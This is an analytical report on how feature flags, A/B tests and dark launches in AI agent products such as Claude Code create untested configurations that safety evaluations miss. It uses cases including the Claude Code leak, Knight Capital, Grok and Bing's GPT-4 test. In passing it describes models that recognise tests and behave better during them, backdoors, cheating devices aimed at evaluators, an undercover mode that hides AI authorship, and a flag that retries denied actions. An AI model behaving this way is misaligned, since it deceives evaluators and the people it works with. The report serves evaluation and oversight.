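# Hidden experimental modes in deployed AI products and their effect on safety evaluation

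## Feature flags, A/B tests and dark launches in an agent product

A hidden mode is a behaviour of a deployed product that the maker has not disclosed to some party with a stake in it, such as users, outside evaluators, the maker's own safety reviewers or regulators. Most hidden modes come from ordinary software practice. Firms ship unfinished features switched off, compare versions by giving them to different groups of users, and change how an installed program behaves by editing a setting on a server. Websites have worked this way since at least 2009. Firms now do the same with AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other services.

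A bad feature flag on a shopping site may reduce sales. In an agent product, a flag can determine whether the program asks before it deletes a directory on the user's computer, where it often acts with nobody watching each step. Safety testing before release covers one or a few of the possible settings, so users may get settings that were not tested.

### One request through a coding agent

Coding agents are the easiest agents to study from the inside because many of their makers publish the source code. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven of them, including OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code (using source code that leaked in March 2026). It defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which is all the software around the model (control loop, tools, memory, permissions, sandbox and instructions). It also compares versions of eight agents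 three months apart and finds that rules of behaviour were moving from the written instructions into configuration.

Many of those settings are feature flags, or feature toggles, which are switches in the code that turn a behaviour on or off for everyone or for chosen users. A configuration is the full combination of model version, harness and flags that a given user gets at a given time.

Claude Code turns on some of its features through flags it fetches from Anthropic, according to *Environment variables*, a page of the product's documentation. Part of the configuration therefore comes from a server before the developer has typed anything.

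The harness then assembles the system prompt, the standing instructions that set the model's role, its constraints and the form of its answers. The harness sends these instructions again with every request (*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, 2026). *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) lists their parts in mainstream agents as identity, memory, guidance on tools, facts about the machine, behavioural rules and special skills. OpenDev, the agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), attaches a condition to each section, tests the conditions at start-up and joins the sections whose conditions are met. If a flag supplies one of those conditions, one user's prompt can include an instruction to confirm before deleting files while another's omits it.

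Feature flags can also change the memory that a model reads. Claude Code loads instruction files written by the user and notes that the agent wrote in earlier sessions. Anthropic describes both as context, which the harness does not enforce. For its experiments, *HARBOR* (2026) uses a Python port of Codex that has one flag for a memory index across sessions and another for compressing long conversations. When a conversation is compressed, the summary can leave out a restriction that the user stated earlier.

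The request now goes to a particular model version at a particular reasoning effort, the amount of computation the model spends on a problem before answering. Both can change within days. Anthropic (2026) recorded in the Claude Code changelog on 3 November that some subagents, helpers started by a main agent, would no longer inherit the session's effort level. Six days later, Claude Fable 5.2 became the default Fable model, and users on two plans who had saved the previous version were switched to it immediately. These changes came with new releases, but a flag service can make similar ones without a release. Conffab's *Optimising GenAI at Runtime with Experimentation and Guardrails* summarises a talk about a LaunchDarkly product that delivers an agent's model, prompt, parameters and tools at run time.

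The model replies with a finished answer or a tool call, such as one to read a file or run the tests. Claude Code users lose an "advisor" tool if their program does not fetch feature flags. *From Translation to Superset* (2026) lists 30 flags in a Python port of Codex. Three of them cover starting and coordinating up to 100 further agents.

The harness applies its permission rules before a tool runs. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user approves most edits, shell commands and network calls. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions instead. A session's starting mode depends on the program version, the user's plan and settings, and whether Anthropic has temporarily disabled auto mode remotely, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* page. The port in *From Translation to Superset* has one flag that turns on an automated risk assessment before each tool call and another that makes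 the agent retry denied actions with adjusted parameters. Both are on by default, but safety evaluators would want to know whether each is on in the agent they are testing.

The harness passes the tool's result back to the model and the loop starts again. Fixing one test may take dozens of passes.

### How flags work and how firms use them

A feature flag is an ordinary conditional in code. *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (Hodgson, 2017) gives the example of a game with an old and a new version of one calculation. Before the calculation, the program checks the flag and runs the new version if the flag is on. A separate component supplies the flag's value, which can differ between users.

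The firm sets a build-time flag when it builds the program, and can leave switched-off code out of the shipped version. A runtime flag is set while the program runs, often from the firm's server, so the firm can change behaviour without a new release. Claude Code uses both kinds, according to *Feature Flags & Hidden Commands*, a personal page about its source code. A flag's value can also come from several sources, ranked by priority. In the agent that *HARBOR* describes, a runtime override comes first, followed by a build-time flag, an environment variable (a setting in the user's operating system), and the default, which applies only when none of the others is set.

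Feature flags resemble the options in a settings menu. *Software Development with Feature Toggles* (Mahdavi-Hezaveh, Dremann and Williams, 2019) summarises interviews that found ten kinds of difference between the two. For example, developers operate flags while end users operate options, and developers expect to remove a flag eventually. *An Extended Model of Software Configuration* (Mahdavi-Hezaveh, Fatima and Williams, 2022) acknowledges that the distinction is blurred in practice. Users of OpenAI's Codex CLI, for instance, can list the program's flags and switch them on or off, according to its *Codex CLI features* page.

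Several ways of releasing software depend on flags. An A/B test randomly assigns users to different versions, called arms, keeps each user in the same arm throughout, and compares the results. A staged rollout gives a change to a growing share of users and can be stopped or reversed. Hodgson's game studio starts with 1% of users, a first step engineers call a canary release, and watches engagement and revenue among users with and without the change before going further. For an agent, engagement and revenue would not show that the new version had become easier to attack.

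A dark launch runs new code in the live product without announcing it, and users see either none of its results or only a few users see them. In *Decoupling Deployment and Release*, Tiwari (2013) credits the term to Facebook, whose engineers simulated the load of many real users on a feature well before its release. A kill switch is a flag that lets operators turn off a working feature at once.

Anthropic rolled out auto mode in Claude Code in stages, which it announced publicly. It first offered the mode to Team users as a research preview, with Enterprise and API users to follow within days, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Auto mode has been the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans since 14 August 2026, and version 2.1.283 extended the default to interactive sessions on every plan. Even with these announcements, two people using Claude Code on the same day in September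 could be working under different permission checks.

Hodgson sorts flags into four types by purpose, each with its own expected lifetime.

| Type | Purpose | Expected lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Ship unfinished code switched off | A week or two; longer if the firm holds a finished feature back, for example for a marketing campaign |
| Experiment | Send users to the arms of an A/B test | Hours to weeks |
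| Operations | Let operators disable or reduce a feature quickly | Mostly short, but a few kill switches stay almost indefinitely |
| Permission | Give a feature to some users only, such as staff, beta testers or paying customers | Up to several years |

Permission flags control which users get a feature and are separate from the permission rules on an agent's tools. The lifetimes in the table are Hodgson's advice as a consultant, and other accounts differ. Mahdavi-Hezaveh, Dremann and Williams class operations flags as long-lived and add a fifth type, for testing and debugging. Observed lifetimes are longer than the table suggests. Mahdavi-Hezaveh, Fatima and Williams cite a study of 12 code repositories in which developers took 49 weeks to remove 75% of flags.

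A flag can also change type during its life. Hodgson describes a panel of recommended products that starts behind a release flag, moves to an experiment flag and ends behind an operations flag. As it does, control passes from developers to product managers. If an agent feature went through the same changes, a safety reviewer who had approved it at the first stage might have no contact with the people who later decided which users received it.

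Firms have good reasons to use feature flags, A/B tests and dark launches. Releasing a change to 1% of users first protects the other 99% if it is faulty. A runtime flag can turn the change off in minutes, whereas a new release has to wait for users to install it. This makes agents safer, since Anthropic can disable auto mode from its servers if the classifier turns out to have a serious flaw. A rule against flags would therefore make some products less safe. Flags also let firms measure how a change performs with real users, whose requests are more varied than those in any prepared test. InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) reports that Datadog, a monitoring company, now sells a tool for comparing versions of an agent on live traffic.

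### Pre-deployment evaluation and system cards

Pre-deployment evaluation is safety testing before a model or product reaches users. Testers measure dangerous abilities, such as finding weaknesses in other people's software, and check how the system responds to harmful requests and to attacks, such as instructions planted in a web page that an agent reads. A common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or attacks that produce the harmful result. Developers report the testing in a system card, a document usually published with a new model. Some also give outside evaluators access before release.

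To interpret such a result, a reader has to know which system was tested and under what conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists what identifies the system (name, version, whether it is a fine-tuned variant) and the background conditions, including settings, tools, means of access and computing budget. Actual reports give some of these details. *Take It From Here* (2026), which tests coding agents on taking over existing projects, states the harness version, model, reasoning effort and time limits, and leaves the remaining parameters at the harness and service defaults. It also reports that the Codex configuration specified write access to the workspace only, but the processes that the researchers inspected ran with full access.

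Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an outside test in which none of 720 planted-instruction attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The test used Claude Code 2.1.205, and Claude Code's documentation now refers to version 2.1.302. Anthropic also noted that a newer release of OpenAI's competing review mode could change how the two modes compare.

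### Four senses of "hidden"

People who call a mode hidden may mean that users do not know about it, or that some other party does not. A mode can easily be hidden in one of these senses but not the other, as some invented cases show.

A firm runs an A/B test on a shorter system prompt. Its safety reviewers have examined both arms, an outside laboratory has tested both, and the regulator has a description of each. Users see only the product's name and version number, so the mode is hidden only from them. The firm might defend this by arguing that users who knew their arm would behave differently and spoil the comparison.

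Another firm invites 2,000 customers to try a long-term memory feature and explains to them exactly what it does. The outside laboratory evaluating the product received a copy without the feature and does not know it exists. Readers will still assume that the laboratory's published report covers the product.

At a third firm, the product team raises the limit on commands an agent may run between confirmations from 5 to 40. The new limit appears in every user's settings menu, so the firm's safety reviewers could find it by opening the product. But nobody told them about the change, and the approval they gave for a limit of 5 is now attached to a limit of 40 that they did not assess.

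In the last case, a hospital supplier switches on a new function with a runtime flag and tells its customers, its own reviewers and an outside laboratory, but does not update the description it filed with the regulator. Whether it had to update that filing depends on which law applies.

A firm can also disclose that a flag exists without disclosing its current value or which users get which value. Anthropic's documentation, for example, lists features that depend on fetched flags but does not give the flags' current values. Hodgson recommends that every system with flags let its operators look up the current values, but this helps an outside evaluator only if the firm shares them.

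### Backdoors, test recognition and cheating devices

Three other things can make a system behave differently in testing and in use, and it is easy to confuse them with hidden modes.

A planted backdoor is a harmful behaviour that someone has built in to appear on a secret trigger, such as a particular phrase in a prompt. The maker can normally look up a flag's name and recorded value, but a backdoor may sit in the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, where no list of flags will reveal it.

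Evaluation tasks often look artificial, so a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary work. This can happen even when the configuration is identical in both settings, because the difference arises inside the model.

A cheating device is a mechanism that the maker builds to detect a test and change the product's behaviour during it. In the best-known case, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised emissions tests and ran the full exhaust controls only during them. A firm could use a feature flag for the same purpose by giving evaluators' accounts a safer configuration, and only that purpose would distinguish it from an ordinary permission flag.

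An evaluator can get an unusual configuration even when no one has such a purpose. In the first session after a fresh install, Claude Code may lack features that depend on flags, and it may start in Manual mode on a plan that otherwise starts in auto mode, because the flags arrive during that session. An evaluator who reinstalls the program on a clean machine for every test could end up testing only the first-session configuration. Evaluators can also stop the program from fetching flags, so that every flag takes its built-in default. Anthropic added a setting on 6 November 2026 that does this without turning off usage reporting. Turning off fetching makes a test easier to repeat, but users who leave fetching on may never have the configuration being tested.

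## Switched-off features and flag debt

A copy of Claude Code that never fetches its flags still contains code that those flags control. A safety evaluator has to decide whether a switched-off feature belongs to the deployed product, which depends mainly on who can switch it on. If users must first install a new release, an evaluator can test the feature when that release appears, but if the maker can switch it on from a server, users may have it before any outside evaluator knows it exists.

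Outsiders can rarely see which switched-off features a commercial product contains. Claude Code is an exception because Anthropic published the program's source code by mistake.

### The Claude Code leak

Before publishing a program like Claude Code, a firm uses a tool called a bundler to combine its source files and compress them into code that is hard to read. A source map is a debugging file that links the compressed code to the original. Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code with a source map on npm, the public registry from which developers install it. The security researcher Chaofan Shou found the file on 31 March 2026 and posted about it on X, and other developers copied the code to GitHub within hours, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). The map pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage with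 nearly 2,000 files and about 500,000 lines of code, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*.

Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote that the release process had a few manual steps and that staff had done one incorrectly. He proposed more automation, with Claude checking the results, according to DevOps Daily's *Claude Code Source Leaked via npm Source Maps*.

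Axios also cites an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the code contained dozens of flags for capabilities that appear fully built but had not shipped. Outside developers who read the code make more specific claims. Many of them publish on personal sites, and they contradict each other in places.

### What the unreleased features would do

Kairos, an assistant that runs in the background, attracted the most attention of these features. According to AkitaOnRails (2026), it would receive a short prompt at regular intervals and decide each time whether to act or stay quiet. It would keep a daily log and postpone any action that would hold up the user's work for more than 15 seconds. It also has its own tools for sending the user files and notifications and for following pull requests (proposed code changes).

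A related flag, Proactive, usually appears alongside Kairos in the code. *The Unreleased Feature Pipeline*, a chapter of an online book about the source code, quotes a condition that applies special settings when proactive mode is active and the user is not looking at the terminal window. The chapter interprets these settings as permission to work autonomously, but the quoted lines do not include the settings. If the interpretation is right, the agent would have the most freedom when the user was least likely to notice a mistake. Tests in which a user types a request and waits for the result would not cover that situation.

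Other flags concern several agents working together. In Coordinator Mode, one agent assigns tasks to workers that run in parallel. In Agent Swarms, a separate feature, a leader and its teammates share a memory. Barbaste and colleagues found that Claude Code's multi-agent pipeline enforces phases of research, synthesis, implementation and verification, and limits each helper to a list of permitted tools.

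Undercover mode is for Anthropic employees who use Claude Code in public code repositories. It removes Anthropic-specific names, including "Claude Code", so that the contribution appears to be entirely human work, Scientific American reported. According to a code comment quoted by the software company Tenki, the mode guards against leaks of model codenames, and nobody can force it off. Tenki objects that the instructions go further than this purpose requires, because they also forbid the model to reveal that it is an AI.

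### What the flag counts measure

Published counts of Claude Code's flags differ widely because people counted different things. *The Unreleased Feature Pipeline* lists 89 distinct build-time flags by name. It also counts 32 references in the code to the Coordinator Mode flag and 154 to Kairos. *Claude Code Hidden Features*, from the hobby site Claude Buddy Checker, gives 44 internal flags. Other developers use the same figure for build-time flags on features they judged finished but unreleased. *Claude Code's Secret Features* repeats the figure of 89 and adds more than 500 runtime flags and more than 291 places where the code checks whether the user works for Anthropic.

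The number of flags is a poor guide to the number of hidden features. Two of the 89 build-time flags only record which version of a standard system library the program uses. Another, referenced 107 times, belongs to auto mode, which Anthropic has since made the default. Many of the rest appear only once or twice, which suggests they belong to prototypes.

The lists also conflict. The table in *Claude Code's Secret Features* includes build-time flags named HEARTH, NOTEBOOK and INTEROP, none of which appears in the named list of 89. Evaluators would have to check any claim from these sites against the program itself.

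### Reachable and unreachable code

When Anthropic builds Claude Code, the bundler replaces each build-time flag with the word "true" or "false". If the value is false, the code behind the flag can never run, so the bundler deletes it. That build does not contain the feature, so no server message or setting can start it. The leak still exposed such code because the archive held the source files from before the bundler deleted it.

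Code behind a runtime flag stays in the program even when the flag is off. According to *Claude Code's Secret Features*, Claude Code gets its flag values from a service called GrowthBook, which returns false for the hidden features to accounts outside Anthropic. Anthropic could switch on such a feature for any group of users by changing the value GrowthBook returns.

The table applies this distinction to the reported features, using the type of flag that the outside developers identified.

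| Feature | Reported control | Could a server switch it on in the public build? |
|---|---|---|
| Kairos, the background assistant | Build-time flag | No |
| Coordinator Mode | Build-time flag | No |
| Agent Swarms | Runtime flag | Yes |
| Scratchpad, storage shared between agents | Runtime flag | Yes, if the surrounding code is in the build |
| Auto Dream, automatic tidying of the agent's memory | Runtime flag, plus a build-time flag for one trigger | Probably, but the accounts conflict |
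| Undercover mode | Check for an employee build | No |

The accounts agree most about Kairos, which kuber.studio's *Claude Code's Entire Source Code Got Leaked via a Sourcemap in npm* also describes as completely absent from builds for outside users. There is less agreement about Auto Dream than about any other feature. *Inside Claude Code* treats it as part of Kairos and therefore as missing from the published program, while *Claude Code's Secret Features* lists it with its own runtime flag. Both could be partly right, since a runtime flag has no effect inside code that the bundler has deleted. For the same reason, the environment variable that *The Unreleased Feature Pipeline* mentions for Coordinator Mode would do nothing in a build without the feature.

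Users of version 2.1.88 therefore could not access the always-on assistant, the most alarming feature in the press coverage. Features that Anthropic could apparently have switched on remotely, such as Agent Swarms, received less attention, but an evaluator with limited time should start with them.

Code that is unreachable in one build may be reachable in the next. On 31 March, developers found Buddy, an on-screen companion, among the unreleased features in the leaked code. According to Claude Buddy Checker, Anthropic removed Buddy in version 2.1.97 on 9 April without mentioning it in the changelog. More than 500 developers then signed a petition, so the feature had presumably reached users before its removal. A two-week evaluation could have missed the entire period when it was available.

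A feature the public can't reach can still be in daily use inside the company. oldeucryptoboi writes in *The Claude Code Leak* that Anthropic had a fix for false claims by the model but kept it to employee builds, so staff and customers used the same model with different harnesses. The evidence for this is thin. The post attributes a false-claim rate of 29–30% to the standard model, whereas *Inside Claude Code* attributes a rate of around 30% to an unreleased model codenamed Capybara. If the figure belongs to Capybara, the extra instructions in the fix may have been part of testing a new model. But the employee checks in the code show that the two builds differ, and a safety reviewer at Anthropic who tested the employee build would not have tested what customers use.

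Undercover mode raises a different problem because it can affect people who do not have access to it. The public build does not contain the mode and no customer can turn it on, but the maintainers of a public project may receive code from it without knowing that an AI wrote it.

A workable rule is to count a feature as deployed if someone can start it in the program users already have by changing a server value, a setting or an account. With more than 500 runtime flags, this rule could cover far too much. Evaluators could reasonably concentrate on flags that affect the agent's tools, permissions, memory, instructions or choice of model, and ignore values such as those in Claude Code that only determine what share of usage events the program records.

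Makers could also object that a switched-off feature does no harm and that they will test it before switching it on. This is a fair answer for a feature in active development, but a weaker one for old code, which can start running again without anyone deciding that it should.

### How long flags last

Flag debt is the extra work and risk created by keeping old flags, and the code behind them, after they are no longer needed. The name comes from technical debt, programmers' term for shortcuts that make later work harder. Developers tend not to test the code on the unused side of a flag as they change the program around it. After some years, that code may no longer work as it once did, and the people who understood it may have left.

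Studies of flag lifetimes mostly use open-source projects, where researchers can read the full history of the code. Hoyos and colleagues studied 12 Python repositories, in which developers removed 75% of flags within 49 weeks, and surveyed 61 practitioners. They found that some flags stayed much longer than their developers had intended, as Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues report in their 2022 paper. Rahman and colleagues examined 39 releases of Google Chrome from 2010 to 2015 and found that 53% of its release flags lasted more than ten releases, according to the 2019 survey of practices by Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues.

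*Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (Tërnava, 2026) has the most detailed measurements. Tërnava reconstructed when developers added and removed each flag in Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers, and GitLab, a platform for developing software.

| | Kubernetes | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Period with flags | 8 years 7 months | 5 years 1 month |
| Flags added | 603 | 3,442 |
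| Flags removed | 448 | 3,038 |
| Active flags at the end | 155 | 403 |
| Median lifespan | 734 days | 185 days |
| Active flags older than any the project ever removed | 8 | 25 |

Kubernetes and GitLab developers removed most of their flags, but additions still exceeded removals by about 35% in Kubernetes and 13% in GitLab. Tërnava regards the flags in the last row as permanent in practice. One of GitLab's had been active for more than 1,845 days, although GitLab instructs developers in its documentation to remove a flag once its feature is stable.

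The median lifespans include flags that were still active when the study ended, using a statistical method that treats each as having lasted at least until then. Counting only removed flags would make lifetimes look much shorter, since the flags already removed from Kubernetes had lasted 472 days on average. Some of the monthly counts are less reliable because reorganising a file could register as many removals and additions at once. On one day in April 2022, the Kubernetes record shows 112 additions and 123 removals, mostly because developers had alphabetised the list.

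The median flag lasted about six releases in both projects. This probably does not hold for coding agents. Claude Code went from version 2.1.88 at the end of March to 2.1.302 by early December, almost one version number a day, so six releases would take about a week. No comparable study of a commercial AI product exists, because outsiders normally cannot read its code history.

It is also unclear whether flags lead to more defects. *How the Adoption of Feature Toggles Correlates with Branch Merges and Defects* (Prutchi, Campos Junior and Murta, 2021) identified 949 open-source projects that had adopted a flag framework, a ready-made library for managing flags. After excluding projects with too little history, the researchers compared the rest before and after adoption and checked the results against projects without such a framework. After adoption, combining different developers' work became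 easier and the total time spent fixing defects rose, but the researchers could not confirm that flags had caused the rise. They also measured flag adoption in general, so their result is little evidence about old flags in particular. Investigations of individual failures provide better evidence of what neglected flags can do.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital, an American brokerage that accounted for about 10% of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a mistake with an old flag. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated and set out the sequence of events in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

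The fault was in a program that split customers' orders, called parent orders, into smaller child orders to send to the markets. Knight stopped using one of the program's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code in place, where the program could still run it. A counter had stopped Power Peg from sending more child orders once the market had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to another part of the program, which left Power Peg with no working instruction to stop. Knight did not test whether Power Peg still worked after the change.

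In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its developers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag to activate the new code. They meant to delete Power Peg, so that setting the flag to "yes" would start the new function. Knight installed the new code on its eight servers in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one server. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed. The staged rollout could not expose the error either, because orders for the new programme did not arrive until 1 August.

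Before the market opened at 9:30 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff did not act on them. When trading began, seven servers processed the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders without counting how many the market had already filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

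Knight's staff made the problem worse when they first tried to fix it. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then also ran Power Peg when they received the flag.

A test of the intended configuration, the new code with the flag set to "yes", would have passed, because that combination worked on all seven servers that had the new code. To find the fault, a tester would have had to check what was on each server or run code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the deployment could have prevented the losses, and that a retest in 2005 could have shown that Power Peg no longer stopped.

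Makers of AI products often treat a return to the previous version as the safe response to a faulty change. When Knight attempted this repair, the previous version was dangerous because the flag meant something different in it. A firm that relies on rolling back an agent would have to test the earlier version with the flag values now in use.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty, according to the SEC's press release (2013). It merged with another trading firm, GETCO, in July 2013, according to the SEC order, although Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues write that it went bankrupt.

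### Grok, July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler on the social network X. In a statement reposted as *groks instructies*, xAI blamed old instructions that had become active again.

xAI described two rounds of testing before a new model reaches X. It first evaluates the model alone. It then connects the model to the Grok account and tests the whole system, including the system prompt and tools. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code "upstream" of the Grok account, meaning code that handles a request before it reaches the model. This change added a set of deprecated instructions to what the model received. Deprecated instructions are ones that developers have marked as out of use.

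xAI noticed the posts the next morning and tried to identify which of the added lines had caused them. It blamed three. One told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human in an engaging way. In a thread with extremist posts, Grok then continued in the same style. xAI switched the account off at about 3:13 p.m., some 16 hours after the update. Other services using its models were not affected, according to the statement.

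If this account is correct, tests of the model and its intended system prompt could not have caught the problem, because the faulty instructions were added later from another source. Reading xAI's published system prompt would not have revealed them either. A tester would have needed the complete text that the model received after the update. xAI later recreated the threads that had set off the offensive replies and tested the repaired system on them. A similar test on the evening of 7 July might have stopped the update.

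A rival explanation is that the intended configuration was at fault. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI had added a line to Grok's public instructions telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". If this line was the main cause, an ordinary test of the published prompt could have caught the problem. On 9 July Musk gave a third explanation, saying that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (Engadget, 2025).

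xAI's explanation fits the timing well, since the company observed the failure on the morning after the update. But it comes from the firm responsible, and the statement gives no results from the experiments that singled out the three lines. xAI also announced a new system prompt after the failure, so the end of the offensive posts does not show which instructions had caused them. More than one may have contributed. Nor did xAI say whether a feature flag controlled the old code. The case belongs with flag debt because the cause xAI describes is the same, namely old material that stayed in the system and became active through an unrelated change.

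In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025), a task force of members of the US Congress asked xAI about its testing before deployment. xAI could truthfully answer by describing the two rounds of tests in its statement. It would have been more useful to ask what tests xAI runs when it changes the code around a model that is already in use.

### Owners, expiry dates and automatic removal

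The simplest remedy for flag debt is to give every flag an owner who is responsible for removing it. Meinicke and colleagues collected 100 repositories that use flags and found that having an owner helps to shorten a flag's life, according to the 2022 paper by Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues. Teams that name owners may also be tidier in other ways, so ownership may not explain the whole difference. Owners can also change jobs, which leaves old flags listed under their names with nobody looking after them.

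Developers can also write an expiry date into the flag. In a Kubernetes example from Tërnava's study, the code lists an owner and a planned removal version next to the flag. Even so, the median Kubernetes flag lasts about two years, and eight current flags are older than any removed flag was at removal. A date works better if something happens when it passes, such as a failed build that forces the team to act. Automatically switching off an expired flag would be riskier, because in an agent the flag might control a permission check.

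Some teams follow a one-in-one-out rule, under which a developer must remove an old flag before adding a new one. This keeps the total constant, but it does not stop developers from removing the easy flags and leaving the ones nobody understands.

Uber automated part of the work with a tool called Piranha, which analyses the structure of the code, writes a change that deletes an unused flag and the code that depends on it, and sends the change to the developer who created the flag. Over a year and a half it produced changes for 1,381 flags, and developers accepted 65% of them without edits, according to the 2022 paper by Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues. Uber may have deleted fewer than 1,381 flags, because that figure counts proposed removals. The tool also depends on unused flags being identified correctly, and a flag that the firm turns on once a year can look abandoned for the other eleven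 months.

Few teams apply these remedies consistently. Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues surveyed practitioners from 38 companies and found that every respondent used a dedicated tool to create and manage flags. Clean-up practices were the least used of the four categories of practice they studied.

Some flags should never expire. A kill switch, for example, is useful only if it is still there in an emergency. The developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, keep a list of flags exempt from removal. A firm with a permanent flag has to keep testing its product with the flag on and off. If the flag disables an agent's automatic permission checks, the firm has to test how the agent behaves without them.

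Old features are harder to remove from programs that run on users' own computers. Knight could have checked each of its eight servers, but when the maker of a coding agent deletes an old feature from its source code, users who have not updated still have it. If the maker later reuses the feature's flag name for something new, those older copies may start the old feature, as Knight's eighth server did. The safest practice is never to reuse a flag name.

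## Experiments on live users

An A/B test deliberately gives some users a version of the product whose effects the firm does not yet know, whereas a forgotten flag can put users in an untested configuration by accident. Firms often count A/B tests among their safety and quality checks. OpenAI, for instance, runs a small one as the last step before it releases a new version of a ChatGPT model, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). But the people in the test are using the product for real work, so they lose their files if an agent in the experimental arm deletes the wrong directory.

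Each arm of an A/B test is a deployed configuration, so it needs a safety check before the first user gets it. The test may also evaluate the configuration, but only on the outcomes the firm records. The same applies to a limited launch, in which a firm gives a new model or feature to a small group before everyone else.

### Forty-line plans in Claude Code

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies a project and writes a plan, which the user corrects or approves before the agent changes any code. In March 2026 a developer who paid for Claude Code complained in a blog post that the plans had become terse lists with little explanation. The cause was an A/B test on plan mode, and the developer objected that Anthropic had experimented on a professional tool without telling the people who relied on it.

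An Anthropic engineer replied publicly and took responsibility for the test. The engineer had hypothesized that with shorter plans, users would reach their usage limits less often and still get similar results. (Subscribers can use only a limited amount of model output in a given period, and long plans use up some of it.) The test had several arms, and the developer and a few thousand other users were in the most restrictive one, which capped plans at 40 lines. The engineer ended the test because early results showed little effect on usage limits.

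The developer later removed the technical details from the post, which makes it harder for outsiders to check how the program assigned users to arms and what instructions each arm contained. The engineer's reply is now the best evidence for the hypothesis, the cap and the number of users. Although the engineer ran the test, the reply is believable because the engineer admitted that the idea had not worked.

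Plan length matters because many users treat the plan as their main check on the agent. Anthropic's training lesson *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point* recommends starting sessions in plan mode so that the engineer can correct the approach before any code exists. Otherwise, a reviewer first sees the finished change, which is slow to rework. In *How I Use Claude Code*, Tane (2026) calls separating planning from execution the most important thing he does, and he never lets the agent write code until he has approved a written plan.

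The plan also serves as the agent's instructions. The programmer Armin Ronacher (2025) found that plan mode was largely a prompt, added by the harness, for the agent to write its plan to a file. When the user leaves plan mode, the agent reads the file and works from it. Ronacher could find no other enforcement. A change to that prompt can therefore alter both the plan that the user approves and the instructions that the agent then follows.

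Suppose a user asks the agent to move customer records into a new database. A long plan might state that the agent will delete the old table after copying the data. With only 40 lines for the whole job, the agent might write "migrate customer records" and omit the deletion, so a user who would have objected to it wouldn't see it in the plan. In Manual mode the harness might still prompt the user before the agent runs the deletion command, but in auto mode a second model decides whether to allow the command and has to judge whether the user wanted the table deleted.

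The cap could also have made users safer, because people may read a short plan more carefully than a long one. Anthropic ran a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers in which each session included one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They were checking single commands rather than plans, but the result suggests that people who have to approve many things stop examining them.

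The 40-line cap may have weakened or improved users' review of plans, and counting how often users reached their limits could not show which. To find out, Anthropic would have had to put known faults into plans of different lengths and compare how many faults users caught. It could have done this with recruited testers on projects where a mistake would do no harm.

### GPT-4 in Bing in India

The plan-mode test was hidden from the users in it. Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India was also hidden from the body that was supposed to approve such tests.

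Microsoft and OpenAI set up the review process of their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a product. Their teams then prepared documents for the board on how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks. Microsoft (2023) described this process to the British government before that year's AI Safety Summit and cited GPT-4 as an example of a model that had gone through it. It also described a second review of its own, which covers the model as part of a finished product.

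In late 2022, before the release of GPT-4, Microsoft gave some Bing users in India results from an early version of the model without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, made this public in June 2024. He told the New York Times that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and that it then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the system more widely (Roose, 2024).

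Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied the claim, saying that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He added that Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, with the approval of a predecessor to the safety board. Once the article appeared, Shaw said the company had found, "after more research", that Bing ran "a small flight" with an early version of the model that became GPT-4. (A flight is Microsoft's term for an experiment on live users.) He confirmed that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand, although it gave approval later.

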